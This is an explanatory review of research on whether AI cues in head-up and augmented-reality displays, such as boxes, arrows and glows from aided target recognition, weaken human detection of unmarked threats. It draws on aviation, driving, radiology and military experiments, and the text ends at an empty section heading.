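# Do AI cues overlaid on a person's view weaken the judgment they are meant to support?

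## What an overlaid cue does, and four claims to keep apart

An overlaid cue is a mark, such as a box, an arrow or a glow, that software places in a person's view of a scene or image to show where something important may be. For example, a soldier might look down a street through a visor and see boxes that the software has drawn around three figures carrying tools. A fourth figure, standing in a doorway with a rifle, has no box. Designers add the boxes to help the soldier find threats, and commanders count on the soldier to catch the software's mistakes. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have been testing whether such cues make those mistakes harder to catch.

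### The displays and the marks on them

Armies are buying displays that could show such marks. Anduril's EagleEye headset may show soldiers compass markers along with icons and tags on key individuals or locations (Nieberg, 2026, *The battery for this next-gen headset is built into the ballistic plate*). The startup Rivet, Anduril's one rival in the US Army's current program, has delivered its first 70 prototype smart glasses. Terrill (2026) reports in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* that Rivet first intended the glasses to give infantry information for targeting and navigation. Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that detects, marks and sometimes classifies possible targets for a human to judge.

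Both devices are head-mounted displays (HMDs), so the imagery moves with the wearer's head. Pilots and drivers more often use a head-up display (HUD), a transparent screen fixed in the forward view. To see something off to the side through a HUD, a pilot must turn the aircraft. HMDs and HUDs can both provide augmented reality (AR), computer imagery added to a view of the real world. Surgeons also use AR, for instance to see the outlines of arteries drawn over the picture from an endoscope. Radiologists use an ordinary monitor, on which computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places in a medical image.

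World-referenced cues stay on the real object, or keep pointing at it, as the head turns (on a HUD, engineers call this conformal). Screen-referenced cues stay at one place on the display wherever the object is. Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* that the F-35 fighter's helmet uses both, with the horizon line and ground targets fixed to the earth and the aiming cross moving with the pilot's head.

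Boxes and arrows are usually world-referenced. A box encloses the suspected object, and an arrow points to objects outside the current view. A soft glow brightens a region without a hard edge, so it singles out one object less precisely. Minimaps and picture cues are normally screen-referenced. A minimap shows the scene from above with the suspected target highlighted, and a picture cue shows what the target looks like but not where it is.

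### Why a cue saves time

The standard explanation rests on a simple model. A person who must find one object among many similar ones inspects them one at a time and stops on reaching the target. On average that happens halfway through, so an unaided search takes

*a* + *nT*/2

seconds, where *n* is the number of objects, *T* is the time to inspect one and reject it, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue reduces the inspections to one, and the search takes *a* + *T*.

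In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (2022), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 25 volunteers in AR headsets look for a particular toy-block object among 32 placed around a room. The team later used the results to estimate *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33 seconds. These values predict that an unaided search should take 4.6 + (32 × 0.33)/2, or about 9.9 seconds, and a perfectly cued one 4.6 + 0.33, or about 4.9. The measured averages were 10.2 seconds with no cue and 4.87 with an arrow. The match does not confirm the model, since the constants were estimated from these same times. In the model, the cue saves about five seconds because the wearer inspects one object instead of an average of 16.

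The other cues fell in between. Searches took 6.67 seconds with the minimap, because people had to match a view from above to the one in front of them, and 9.21 seconds with the picture, because they still had to hunt.

By this arithmetic, the time the cue saves grows with clutter, from a third of a second with four objects in view to about 16 seconds with a hundred. The person would otherwise have spent that time looking at other things. Skipping them does no harm in the toy-block room, because there was exactly one target and the cue was always right. On the street, the skipped inspections include the one that would have found the rifle. With the cue, confirming and responding take up over nine-tenths of the time that remains, so anyone who wants to go faster still has little to cut except the check.

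Real searches are less orderly than this model. Colour or size can guide people past many objects without their having to look at each one. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) offer the model only as a reasonable approximation in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*.

### Scoring the answers

Accuracy matters as well as speed. Researchers describe it using signal detection theory, which sorts every judgment into one of four categories. Calling an armed figure armed is a hit, and failing to do so is a miss. Calling an unarmed figure armed is a false alarm, and judging it unarmed is a correct rejection.

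The invented counts below are for a soldier who judges 100 armed and 100 unarmed figures. The soldier's sensitivity and response criterion determine these counts. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well a person can tell armed from unarmed figures. The response criterion (*c*) is how much evidence the person wants before answering "armed", so a higher *c* means more caution about giving that answer.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | *d′* | *c* |
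|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| With cue A | 80 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| With cue B | 80 | 20 | 12 | 88 | 2.02 | 0.17 |

Both cues raise the hits from 70 to 80. Cue B helps the soldier tell armed people from unarmed ones. Cue A only makes the soldier more likely to answer "armed", which also leads the soldier to mistake ten more unarmed people for armed ones. Readers can't distinguish these two effects in a study that reports only hits.

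The absence of a mark also moves the criterion. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision software, argues that clinicians take the lack of an alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe, and more strongly the more they trust the system. This inference is reasonable up to a point. If one figure in four is armed, and the software marks nine in ten of the armed figures and one in ten of the unarmed, the chance that an unmarked figure is armed falls from 25% to under 4%. A sensible person would therefore look less at unmarked figures.

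### Four claims, four comparisons

Worries about overlaid cues tend to arrive as a single worry, but they contain at least four claims. Each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What a test must compare |
|---|---|
| Cues make uncued targets easier to miss | Detection of the same uncued target with cues on other objects and with no cues at all |
| People follow wrong cues | Answers to the same items with a wrong cue and with no cue |
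| Trust exceeds what the cue has earned | Trust in the cue, stated or shown in behaviour, against how often the cue is right |
| A human in the loop therefore gives little oversight | Errors of the person and the cue together against errors of the cue alone |

The claim about uncued targets (things the person should find but the system has not marked) can hold even when the person uses the cues sensibly. A soldier might know the software's error rates exactly, inspect every box and reject the wrong ones, and still have good reason to spend less time on unmarked figures. That soldier will miss more of them than before, but the cues may be worth having anyway. Suppose the soldier finds 70 of 100 armed figures unaided, and with cues finds 86 of the 90 that the software marks but only 4 of the 10 it leaves out. Detection of unmarked armed figures has dropped from 70% to 40%, but total misses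 have dropped from 30 to 10. Comparing marked with unmarked targets within the cued condition would not test the claim, because a gap between them may only mean that the marks work.

People can also follow a wrong cue without trusting it too much. In Warden and colleagues' 2023 experiment, which used 48 objects that were hard to tell apart, people working without a cue chose correctly only about 65% of the time. Someone with that accuracy who receives a cue that is right 95% of the time will do best by always following it, even though they will then be wrong whenever the cue is wrong. Because about a third of answers were wrong without a cue, an unaided condition is needed to separate the errors a cue causes from those people would have made anyway. Changing an answer after seeing a cue is not in itself a sign of bias. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS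 Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) sometimes revised a mammogram reading because the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted it over their own first judgment.

Excess trust may cause no visible harm. A person can rate a system far too highly on a questionnaire and still check each mark carefully because the job's rules require it.

The fourth claim is about the human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve or make the decision that a system supports. This claim may follow from the other three, as the word "therefore" suggests, but oversight can also fail for reasons unrelated to perception or trust. A soldier who has sound judgment and doesn't overtrust the software still can't provide oversight with only two seconds per figure and no power to refuse. Conversely, the first three claims could be true to a small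 degree and human oversight could still be a useful check.

The comparison with the cue alone is the easiest for studies to leave out, and it can change the conclusion. One group in the 2023 experiment had cues that were never wrong. With the best of these, the arrow, people scored 92%, a large improvement on 65% unaided but eight points below the 100% that the cue would have scored alone. Because there were no machine errors for people to catch, the result is weak evidence about oversight as such, but it does show that "the cue helps the person" and "the person helps the cue" are separate findings.

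### Four ways to miss the man in the doorway

Even a clean demonstration that the soldier misses the fourth figure leaves open why. At least four processes can produce the same miss.

Attentional tunneling (called cognitive tunneling in older papers) occurs when one source or place holds a person's attention for so long that they miss other important events. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) uses the psychologist Christopher Wickens's definition, in which attention has tunneled when it stays "for a duration that is longer than optimal", given the expected harm from neglecting everything else. Whether ten seconds on the boxes is tunneling or good practice therefore depends on how likely a threat was elsewhere. Tunneling can also happen without an overlay. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines flight 401 were so preoccupied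 with a landing-gear problem that they ignored warnings of their descent, and crashed.

Inattentional blindness means failing to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else, which is narrower than the term's popular use. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) stress in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that the object must be unexpected. A proper test needs an object that people have no reason to look for, a main task that they can complete without noticing it, and a direct question about whether they saw it. Each person can be tested only once, because after the first surprise people start watching for another. The best-known medical example meets this standard well. Radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 20 of 24 failed to report a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. The miss in the doorway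 probably does not qualify, since a soldier on patrol expects armed men. Failing to see a collapsing wall would be a better candidate.

Cues might also reduce this kind of blindness. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) argues that software which highlights every anomaly in a breast image could draw radiologists' attention to findings outside their focus. This seems plausible, but only for anomalies the software can recognise.

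Automation bias means following a system's advice without checking it properly against the evidence. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. People usually picture a commission error, such as the soldier accepting a wrong box. In the doorway example, the soldier makes an omission error, seeing the fourth figure clearly but passing over it because it has no box.

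Or the soldier may have stopped looking. Radiologists have known for decades that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss the next, an effect they call satisfaction of search. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review the effect under the second name, which does not presume a cause. Researchers have disagreed about whether people really quit early. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint faces in photographs of forests and showed different groups the same photograph with one face or two. Their 60 participants found the harder face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when an easy face was also present. When they missed the harder face, they had searched for almost four seconds less if they had already found the easy one. The experiment did not involve AI or cues,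 but a test of uncued targets needs the same design, in which the target and the picture stay the same and only the other target is added or removed.

Eye movements can help tell these apart, though they aren't infallible. A soldier who quit early never looked at the doorway, and one whose attention tunneled kept returning to the boxes while there was still time to look elsewhere. A soldier who made an omission error looked at the doorway and could describe the figure afterwards. The remedy depends on the cause. Hults and colleagues point out that employers might select or train people to be better at finding rare targets they know to expect, but that measures of cognitive ability barely predict who notices something unexpected. To catch the unexpected, they suggest a second reviewer with a different task.

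## Separating the effect of the display from the effect of the cue

Besides boxes, the soldier's visor would show a compass, icons and perhaps a map. Any of these could cover the man in the doorway or hold the soldier's attention, even if the software had marked nobody. If researchers compare soldiers without a visor to soldiers with a cueing visor, they can't tell whether the cue or the display caused a miss. The best evidence on displays alone comes from aviation, where researchers have tested HUDs that show speed, height and course but mark no hazards.

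### The jet on the runway

In the best-known experiment (Fischer, Haines and Price, *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, 1980), eight airline pilots flew a Boeing 727 simulator through low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. They made 18 approaches with a head-up display (HUD) and 13 with conventional instruments. Without warning, they met a wide-bodied jet that had taxied onto the runway. They took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it, and two pilots never saw the jet when using the HUD. But the pilots held their course and height better with the HUD in every condition.

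Those response times come from very few observations. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, a thesis that Christopher Wickens supervised, notes that an experimenter had pointed the jet out to two of the pilots, which left four usable runs with the HUD and two without. The HUD and the instrument panel also differed in the guidance they gave, not only in their position. Late in an approach, the HUD gave the best guidance, while pilots using the panel did better to look out of the window and so had a reason to look at the runway sooner.

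In another part of the same experiment, faulty guidance led the pilots to one side of the runway. Seven of the eight reported that they abandoned the HUD once the runway appeared and steered by eye, which suggests that a HUD doesn't always hold a pilot's attention. But every landing pilot looks for the runway, so this result may not extend to things few of them look for, such as a jet in the way.

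Long also describes two experiments that removed the differences between HUD and panel. Larish and Wickens (1991) displayed the same instruments at the same optical distance in both positions. People reacted faster to an expected warning light when the instruments were head-up, but slower to an unexpected wind-shear warning and to a jet on the runway. In a 1993 follow-up with a more realistic simulator, responses to the jet took 22.47 seconds head-up and 16.25 seconds head-down (with the instruments below the windscreen), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

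Long then repeated the test with 32 licensed pilots, in an experiment better known as Wickens and Long (1995). Each pilot made 36 approaches to a projected runway, some with the flight symbols over the scene and some with identical symbols 13 degrees lower. Half the pilots had a conformal outline that moved with the real runway, and half had a conventional pair of crossed needles. An airliner taxied onto the runway only on the last approach. Long measured the time each pilot took to apply full throttle and raise the nose after leaving the cloud.

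The 25 pilots in the analysis responded later with the symbols head-up (*p* < .04). Long excluded one pilot who had taken part in the earlier study and expected the jet, and six who had seen it but waited to find out whether it would take off in time. The jet stood inside the runway outline, where the display directed the pilots' eyes, so looking in the right direction was not enough for a quick response.

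The experiment was too small to settle whether the conformal outline reduced the delay, with usable data from only 14 pilots in one group and 11 in the other. Long concludes that it did, because the delay came close to significance with the needles (*p* < .06) but not with the outline (*p* < .47). That contrast does not show that the two delays differ, and the direct test of the difference was not significant (*p* < .27).

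A test in real aircraft found the opposite. Richard Newman, of the company Crew Systems, told Long about a certification exercise in which pairs of pilots flew approaches in a Beechcraft King Air. The left-seat pilots, who had a HUD, noticed a runway incursion sooner than the right-seat pilots, who had none. The details were proprietary, and the two pilots differed in seat, and perhaps in duties, as well as in display. Still, the result fits Long's concern that pilots may find it harder to tell the symbols from the runway in a simulator, where a computer draws both, than in an aircraft, where glowing symbols appear against solid ground.

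### What the pooled studies found

Each pilot can be surprised only once, so single experiments on this question stay small. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled every study they could find that compared head-up and head-down versions of the same information. Performance was better with head-up displays on most tasks. It was worse for holding a course in cruise flight and for detecting events on final approach, though the latter only when the events were entirely unexpected. Performance was also better with conformal imagery than with non-conformal imagery.

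If this pattern holds for infantry, a visor without cues should do little to impair a soldier's search for armed men, but it could make the soldier slower to notice a collapsing wall.

The HUD's benefit is clearest for expected events. Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, asked pilots in simulated cruise flight to watch for other aircraft and to follow changes in their commanded heading, speed and height. In the first experiment, 20 pilots detected aircraft better with the HUD but generally followed the commands better with the symbols head-down. Contrast probably explains the head-down advantage. The contrast between symbols and background was at least 80 to 1 on the black head-down panel, but at most 1.35 to 1 when the symbols lay over a clear sky and landscape. In a second experiment with equal contrast, pilots flew equally well with the symbols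 in either position, and detected both aircraft and command changes better with the HUD. Researchers who don't match contrast can easily mistake the effect of a faint display for the effect of its position.

### Scanning against clutter

An overlay saves eye and head movements. In the measurements that Long reviews, people could take in two things up to about 6 degrees apart without moving their eyes. Between about 6 and 22 degrees, they had to move their eyes, but a long movement took hardly more effort than a short one. Beyond that, they also had to turn their heads, and the effort rose with distance. Long measured 24 degrees between the outside view and the attitude indicator in one training simulator, so a HUD could spare a pilot there a head movement at every check of the indicator.

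Overlaying information on a person's view also saves them from refocusing. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) cites an experiment in which refocusing took up to 70 milliseconds per dioptre. One dioptre is about the change in focus from a panel one metre away to the horizon.

Clutter works against these savings. Symbols can hide an object or break up its outline, and people respond more slowly to a target when an irrelevant item is within about one degree of it. Wickens and Ververs found that extra information on the display made pilots worse at detecting both other aircraft and changes in the commands. This also happened when the display was in the head-down position, where the symbols covered none of the scene, so obstruction can't be the whole explanation. Dimming the extra symbols reduced the harm to aircraft detection.

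McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, tested whether people attend together to two things in the same line of sight. Twenty undergraduates watched a simple moving runway with head-up display (HUD) symbols drawn over it. A three-letter code, shown on either the HUD or the runway, indicated which of the two to search for a diamond, meaning that the runway was open, or a stop sign, meaning that it was closed. The experimenters kept the distances between items roughly equal to isolate the effect of whether the code and the target belonged to the same layer.

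Students who had read the code on the HUD took 148 milliseconds longer to find a target on the runway than students who had read it on the runway. Switching from the runway to the HUD added 63 milliseconds. When the code and target shared a layer, a conflicting shape on the other layer made almost no difference to response times, which suggests that the students had ignored that layer. McCann and colleagues explain this by grouping, in which people see the HUD symbols as one object, because they share a colour and stay still, and the moving world behind them as another.

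At the 90 knots that Long's pilots flew, an aircraft covers only about seven metres in 148 milliseconds. McCann and colleagues argue that the delay would be longer in flight, because their students were not controlling the aircraft and knew that half of the trials would require a switch. But because the students expected to switch, the task measured only how long switching takes, whereas a pilot who misses a jet altogether may not have switched at all.

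Long cites a possible reason from Stokes and Wickens (1988). Pilots who look down at a panel know they can't see outside, so they keep a strict habit of looking up. With a head-up display, the outside world is always in front of them, so the habit may lapse.

Long combines the various effects in a simple sum. Let *S* be the benefit of less scanning, *C* the cost of clutter, and *F* the benefit when a conformal symbol fuses with the object it represents. Moving a symbol from head-down to head-up then changes performance by

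*S* − *C* + *F*.

Inside cloud, pilots see no outside scene for the display to clutter or fuse with, so only *S* remains, and Long's pilots held their position better head-up. Below the cloud, pilots with crossed needles did about equally well head-up or head-down, as they would if *S* and *C* cancelled out. Pilots with the runway outline kept their head-up advantage, which Long attributes to *F*. Airspeed appeared as plain digits, which don't fuse with anything in the scene, and pilots controlled it worse head-up below the cloud.

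Long fitted this account to the results after the fact, and an account with three adjustable terms can fit many patterns. But some separate evidence supports *F*. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment by Foyle, McCann and Shelden (1995) in which people had to hold a set altitude while following a path on the ground. Showing the altitude as numbers at a fixed place on the display helped people hold altitude but made them worse at following the path. When the numbers appeared to be part of the scene, along the path, people improved at both tasks.

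The balance also depends on the task. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) pooled 82 effects from 17 studies that compared overlaid with separate displays. Overlays made people faster, with no loss of accuracy, at tasks that required them to combine the display with the world. Separate displays made people more accurate at tasks that required them to concentrate on one or the other. Judging a figure inside a box requires combining the two, while spotting an unmarked figure depends mostly on the scene, so the same visor could help with the first task and hurt the second.

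### When the display gives the head a job

With a helmet display, unlike a fixed HUD, the wearer can aim by pointing the head. Van der Burg and colleagues tested how this affects flying. Eighteen military pilots in a simulator, with only grey cloud visible outside, used a projected horizon line to keep the wings level. In some runs they also had to move their heads to keep a drifting cross inside a circle. The wide circle was 30 degrees across, and the narrow one was 1.5 degrees, about the precision needed to aim a weapon. One minute into each run, the aircraft began a sustained roll to one side, too gently for a pilot in a real aircraft to feel it start.

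| Results from Van der Burg and colleagues | No aiming | Wide circle | Narrow circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way stick movements per minute, outside the sustained roll | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Average greatest tilt during the sustained roll | 11.4° | 14.3° | 17.9° |
| Pilots who steered the wrong way during the sustained roll | 6 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

Pilots kept the cross inside the wide circle practically all the time, so that task was about as easy as aiming can be. Even so, they made more wrong-way movements than without it. (The difference in tilt between the wide circle and no aiming was not statistically reliable.)

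The experiment does not quite establish that this was attentional tunneling, as Van der Burg and colleagues call it. They asked the pilots to give both tasks equal priority, so that instruction may explain some of the loss of flying accuracy. Some of the wrong-way movements could also have come from confusion about direction, since pilots sometimes had to move their head one way to follow the cross and the stick the other way. The horizon line was also on the display in every condition. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a second task and provides little evidence about whether the imagery itself does harm.

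In half of the runs, the experimenters added about 54 small crosses similar to the target in colour and size. This clutter had no measurable effect on flying or aiming, although the pilots found it irritating, especially while aiming. One explanation Van der Burg and colleagues offer is that the target was easy to follow because it moved differently from everything around it. A man standing still in a doorway would not stand out in this way.

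### Augmented reality in cars

Drivers meet hazards at closer range than pilots do, and against a busier background. Wickens and Ververs cite a 1995 experiment by Ward, Parkes and Lindsay in which drivers with a HUD reacted significantly more slowly than drivers without one when the car ahead stopped abruptly. Hults and colleagues cite work on newer AR displays by Wang and colleagues, who found that drivers using an AR HUD were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road. Both results resemble the runway findings, and pedestrians are a common sight on roads.

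The harm probably depends on the road as well as the display. *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency* (2026) treats the traffic scene and the overlay as two loads on the same limited capacity. On this view, an overlay that causes no trouble on a motorway could be too much at a city junction, and drivers with less working memory would reach their limit sooner.

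Many recent experiments compare one overlay with another. In *Eye-Tracking-Based Evaluation of Cognitive Style and Driving Task Effects* (2026), drivers in a simulator saw navigation icons either fixed to the windscreen or anchored to places on the road. The four driving tasks were left turns, lane changes, vehicles approaching from behind and pedestrians passing. In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025) compared three kinds of head-up display information for drivers who had to take over from a partly automated car. Such comparisons can show which format is better, but not whether a driver using it notices as much as one with a clear windscreen.

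Simulator tests may also make icons anchored to the road look more effective than they would be in a real car. In the eye-tracking experiment, the system delay was below 66.6 milliseconds, and the icons stayed aligned with the road because the simulator drew both together. In a real car at 50 km/h, a delay of that length would mean drawing the icon for a position the car had left almost a metre behind. Conformal imagery has an advantage because it stays on the object, so some of that advantage could disappear in real driving.

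### Three conditions instead of two

To separate the display's effect from the cues' effect, an evaluator needs to test people with no display, with the display but no cues, and with both. The invented figures below show how many of 100 people in each condition notice the same unmarked hazard.

| | No display | Display without cues | Display with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visor A | 80 | 72 | 60 |
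| Visor B | 80 | 60 | 72 |

If researchers studying visor A left out the middle condition, they would attribute all 20 additional misses to the cues, although the display caused eight of them. If they did the same with visor B, they would find eight additional misses and might recommend removing the cues. That would be a mistake, because the cues recover 12 of the 20 detections that the display loses. The designers of visor B should instead work on its brightness, clutter or field of view.

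The middle condition is useful only if everything except the cues stays the same, including the headset's weight, the brightness of the symbols, the compass and icons, and the wearer's other tasks. A box also clutters the view, whatever it means. To separate the effect of the clutter from the effect of the advice, an evaluator can add a fourth group who see just as many boxes but know that the boxes carry no information.

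Given the aviation results, the test should also include both hazards that people expect and hazards that they do not. Testing the unexpected hazards takes many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 20% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 80 people in each condition, or 240 in all. Few experiments on overlays come near that number. Most cueing studies save effort by leaving out the condition with no display, as Yeh and colleagues did when they tested soldiers and civilians with cues on half of the targets. This design can isolate the effect of the cue, but it cannot measure the effect of the display itself.

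## Testing whether cues hide the threats they leave unmarked

Yeh and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether cues make an unmarked threat easier to miss, published as a technical report in 1998 and a journal article in 1999. They found that cues made the threat much easier to miss. Later researchers, using more people or different tasks, have mostly found a smaller effect or none they could measure. The exception is a pair of experiments in which each person encountered the unmarked threat only once.

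### The nuclear device beside the tank

Sixteen people, eight army personnel and eight civilians from the University of Illinois, sat in a room whose walls displayed hilly terrain. They wore head-tracked glasses that showed green symbols over the middle of their view, to imitate a helmet display. On each trial they searched three walls for a camouflaged tank, a soldier or a land mine, without knowing which it would be. When they found the target, they pressed a button, judged whether it was friendly or hostile if it was a tank or soldier, and called out its compass bearing. While searching, they also watched a growing bar on the display and pressed another button whenever it passed a mark.

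An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. It was always correct, and it turned into a lock-on mark once the target was in view.

On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, which was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier and was never cued. The experimenters gave it a higher contrast than the other targets, placed it where people were likely to sweep their view across it, and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. Participants reported it on 72% of trials when it was near an uncued soldier, but on only 53% when it was near a cued tank (*p* = .002). They found the tanks and soldiers about 98% of the time. Army personnel and civilians showed the same pattern.

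In this experiment, the lack of an arrow was not a good reason to look less carefully, though a missing mark can be one in other settings. If the experimenters split the devices evenly between tanks and soldiers, a device was equally likely with or without an arrow, at about one trial in ten.

The mines give the clearest measure of the cue's benefit because the same object appeared with and without an arrow. Participants found cued mines much faster, but not significantly more often (*p* = .17), since they could search as long as they liked and found nearly all the mines anyway. In this experiment, the cue saved time on the targets it marked but reduced accuracy on the one it left unmarked.

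Half of the participants saw world-referenced symbols, and the other half saw screen-referenced ones. People with world-referenced symbols found the device more often, but the difference reached significance only on the trials with an uncued soldier (*p* = .05). Yeh and colleagues suggest that fixing the symbols to the terrain draws attention to the scene. But the advantage did not depend on the arrow, so it is not evidence that a world-referenced cue hides less than a screen-referenced one.

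### What else could produce the 19-point drop

Participants could report only one object before the trial ended. Someone who spotted the tank and pressed the button could no longer report the device, even if they would have noticed it a second later. The arrow made the tank quick to find, so participants also had less time to come across the device.

A simple race shows how much this could matter. Suppose that at every moment a person has a fixed chance *d* of finding the device and a fixed chance *o* of finding the other object, and reports whichever comes first. The share of trials on which they report the device is then

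*d* / (*d* + *o*).

This share was 72% when the other object was a soldier, so *d* must be about 2.6 times *o*. If the arrow makes the tank 2.3 times as quick to find as the soldier and has no effect on the search for the device, the share falls to 53%, which is what Yeh and colleagues observed. If the tank is only 1.5 times as quick to find, the share falls to 63%, which would account for about half of the drop. Detection times in the experiment ranged from about 5 to 15 seconds, so both ratios are plausible.

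The race would also explain why, when participants did report the device, they reported it sooner if the nearby tank had a cue. People find a cued tank faster, so they would report the device only if they found it even faster. Yeh and colleagues give another explanation, that the arrow led people to the right part of the terrain, where the conspicuous device then stood out. Both explanations could be true.

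Stopping early is still a failure, because the participants had instructions to put the device first. It resembles the satisfaction of search that radiologists worry about, and a soldier who reports a tank and walks on would make the same mistake. But most soldiers can keep looking after they report something, so for them the loss is probably smaller than 19 points.

A separate problem is that what was near the device changed along with the cue, since tanks always had arrows and soldiers never did. A tank might hold people's attention, or convince them that the search was over, even without an arrow. Placing the device near a mine could have settled this, but the experimenters never did so.

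### Explosives among the rocks

*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) avoided both problems in three experiments. Participants memorised a routine object, such as a rock, a log or a piece of scrap metal, and then searched for it in a natural landscape. On one trial in six, the landscape also contained an improvised explosive device, which the software never cued. As in the earlier study, participants knew what these devices looked like and had been told to prioritise them. This time they could select both objects on the same trial, and cued and uncued routine objects were of the same kinds.

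The first experiment showed photographs on a very wide monitor, and the second showed them through an AR headset with a field of view only 43 degrees wide. In the third, participants moved along a path through a virtual landscape. The cues included arrows, outlines, minimaps and a line from the centre of the display to the target, and many trials combined two of them.

Cues helped a great deal with the routine objects. In the monitor experiment, they cut errors on the routine object from 15% to 6% on trials that also contained an explosive. But participants missed 47.7% of the explosives when the routine object had a cue and 43.5% when it had none, a difference well within the range of chance. The headset experiment found no reliable difference either. In the virtual landscape, people missed about 7 percentage points more of the explosives with cues (95% confidence interval: 3 points fewer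 to 17 points more).

Warden then pooled the 119 participants. Cues on the routine object raised the miss rate for explosives by about 4.5 points, again not a reliable difference (*d* = 0.12, *p* = .14). Here *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small. The interval ran from 1 point fewer misses to 10 points more. These results are compatible with no increase in misses or with an increase large enough to matter to an army, but they are hard to reconcile with an average increase of 19 points under these conditions.

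The estimate is imprecise mainly because each person had only two trials with an explosive and no cue, since there were 11 to 15 kinds of cue to test. A person's unaided score could therefore only be 0, 50 or 100%. Half of the blocks also used cues that were sometimes wrong, which earlier work had found to weaken tunneling. Warden points out that the miss rate was higher with cues in all three experiments and suspects that low statistical power hid a real effect. This is reasonable, but if cues had no effect, all three experiments would still show small increases in misses one time in eight by chance.

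In the monitor experiment, the strongest hint of tunneling came with the best single cue, the line leading to the target. People's miss rate for the explosives was about 11 percentage points higher with the line than with no cue (*p* = .067). Because this was one of several comparisons among cues, the result supports running another experiment more than it supports avoiding guiding lines. Combining two cues did no more harm than using one.

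The explosives' rarity had a far larger effect on misses than the cues did. Participants in the headset experiment missed about 65% of the explosives, which were supposed to be their priority, but only about 11% of the routine objects on the same trials. They could also press a key and move on after finding the routine object, so some may have chosen to stop searching early, as the rules of the 1998 experiment required participants to do.

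### Forty soldiers at a checkpoint

Both of these studies asked people to do little more with a target than find it. Gardony and colleagues (2022) gave 40 active-duty soldiers a harder task in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, each soldier guarded a checkpoint as a uniformed figure approached on foot from 50 or 100 metres away. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot the figure or let him pass. The experimenters blended two patterns, so that some uniforms were clearly friendly or hostile and others were almost evenly mixed.

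Meanwhile, the guard had to press a button to report a civilian, the uncued target, who might appear in one of four windows 12 to 31 degrees from the centre of the view. On half of the trials, the civilian could appear only while the guard was looking at the approaching figure, so guards could not succeed just by scanning the windows.

Each guard completed 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow around him, and 24 with no cue. To imitate the errors of real AiTR, the software also marked about a third of the civilians walking nearby, usually three or four at a time. The marks showed where people were, but not whether they were friendly or hostile.

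Guards reported the civilian in the window 87.5% of the time overall, and neither the box nor the glow produced a clear drop. This null result is more informative than Warden's because the civilian appeared in about 680 trials per condition after exclusions. By a rough calculation that treats those trials as independent, that was enough to detect a drop of about five percentage points. For a civilian like this one, any average drop caused by a cue was probably small.

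But the civilian was easy to notice. He kept moving, used the same four windows, and appeared on about 80% of trials. Guards who never looked directly at him still reported him 72% of the time. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that all of this may have turned an unpredictable side task into a routine second task.

The cues were also weak. Guards did not look at the approaching figure any sooner with a box or a glow than without one, perhaps because he too came from one of only four places. In the terrain experiment, by contrast, the arrow saved people a great deal of time, so it clearly changed how they searched. A mark that doesn't change where people look first is unlikely to make them miss anything else. The guards may also have learned from the false marks to ignore the real one, as the researchers suggest. A fairer test would use a cue that people find useful.

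The soft glow was meant to draw less attention to itself than a box. With the glow, guards spent more time looking away from the approaching figure. But they spent the extra time looking at the roads, walls and sky, not the windows where the civilian appeared, so it didn't help them find him.

The glow may even have made guards more likely to miss civilians who appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure. With the glow, guards reported 81% of these civilians, compared with 90% of those who appeared at a set time. Across all conditions, guards reported 86% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the figure, which implies a rate of about 88% for the box and no-cue conditions together. The researchers treat the result as tentative and report no reliable difference between the glow and no cue on these trials.

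Guards also found the glow more frustrating than having no cue, with average ratings of 45 and 36 out of 100. The box, at 38, did not differ reliably from either. Guards who found the glow more frustrating tended to make more errors in telling friend from enemy (*r* = .36). Several complained of eye discomfort. The likely cause is the grainy texture the experimenters gave the glow to imitate the limited resolution of current AR headsets, which may have appeared to flicker as the figure walked. These results therefore count against this glow more than against soft cues in general.

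### A threat that appears once

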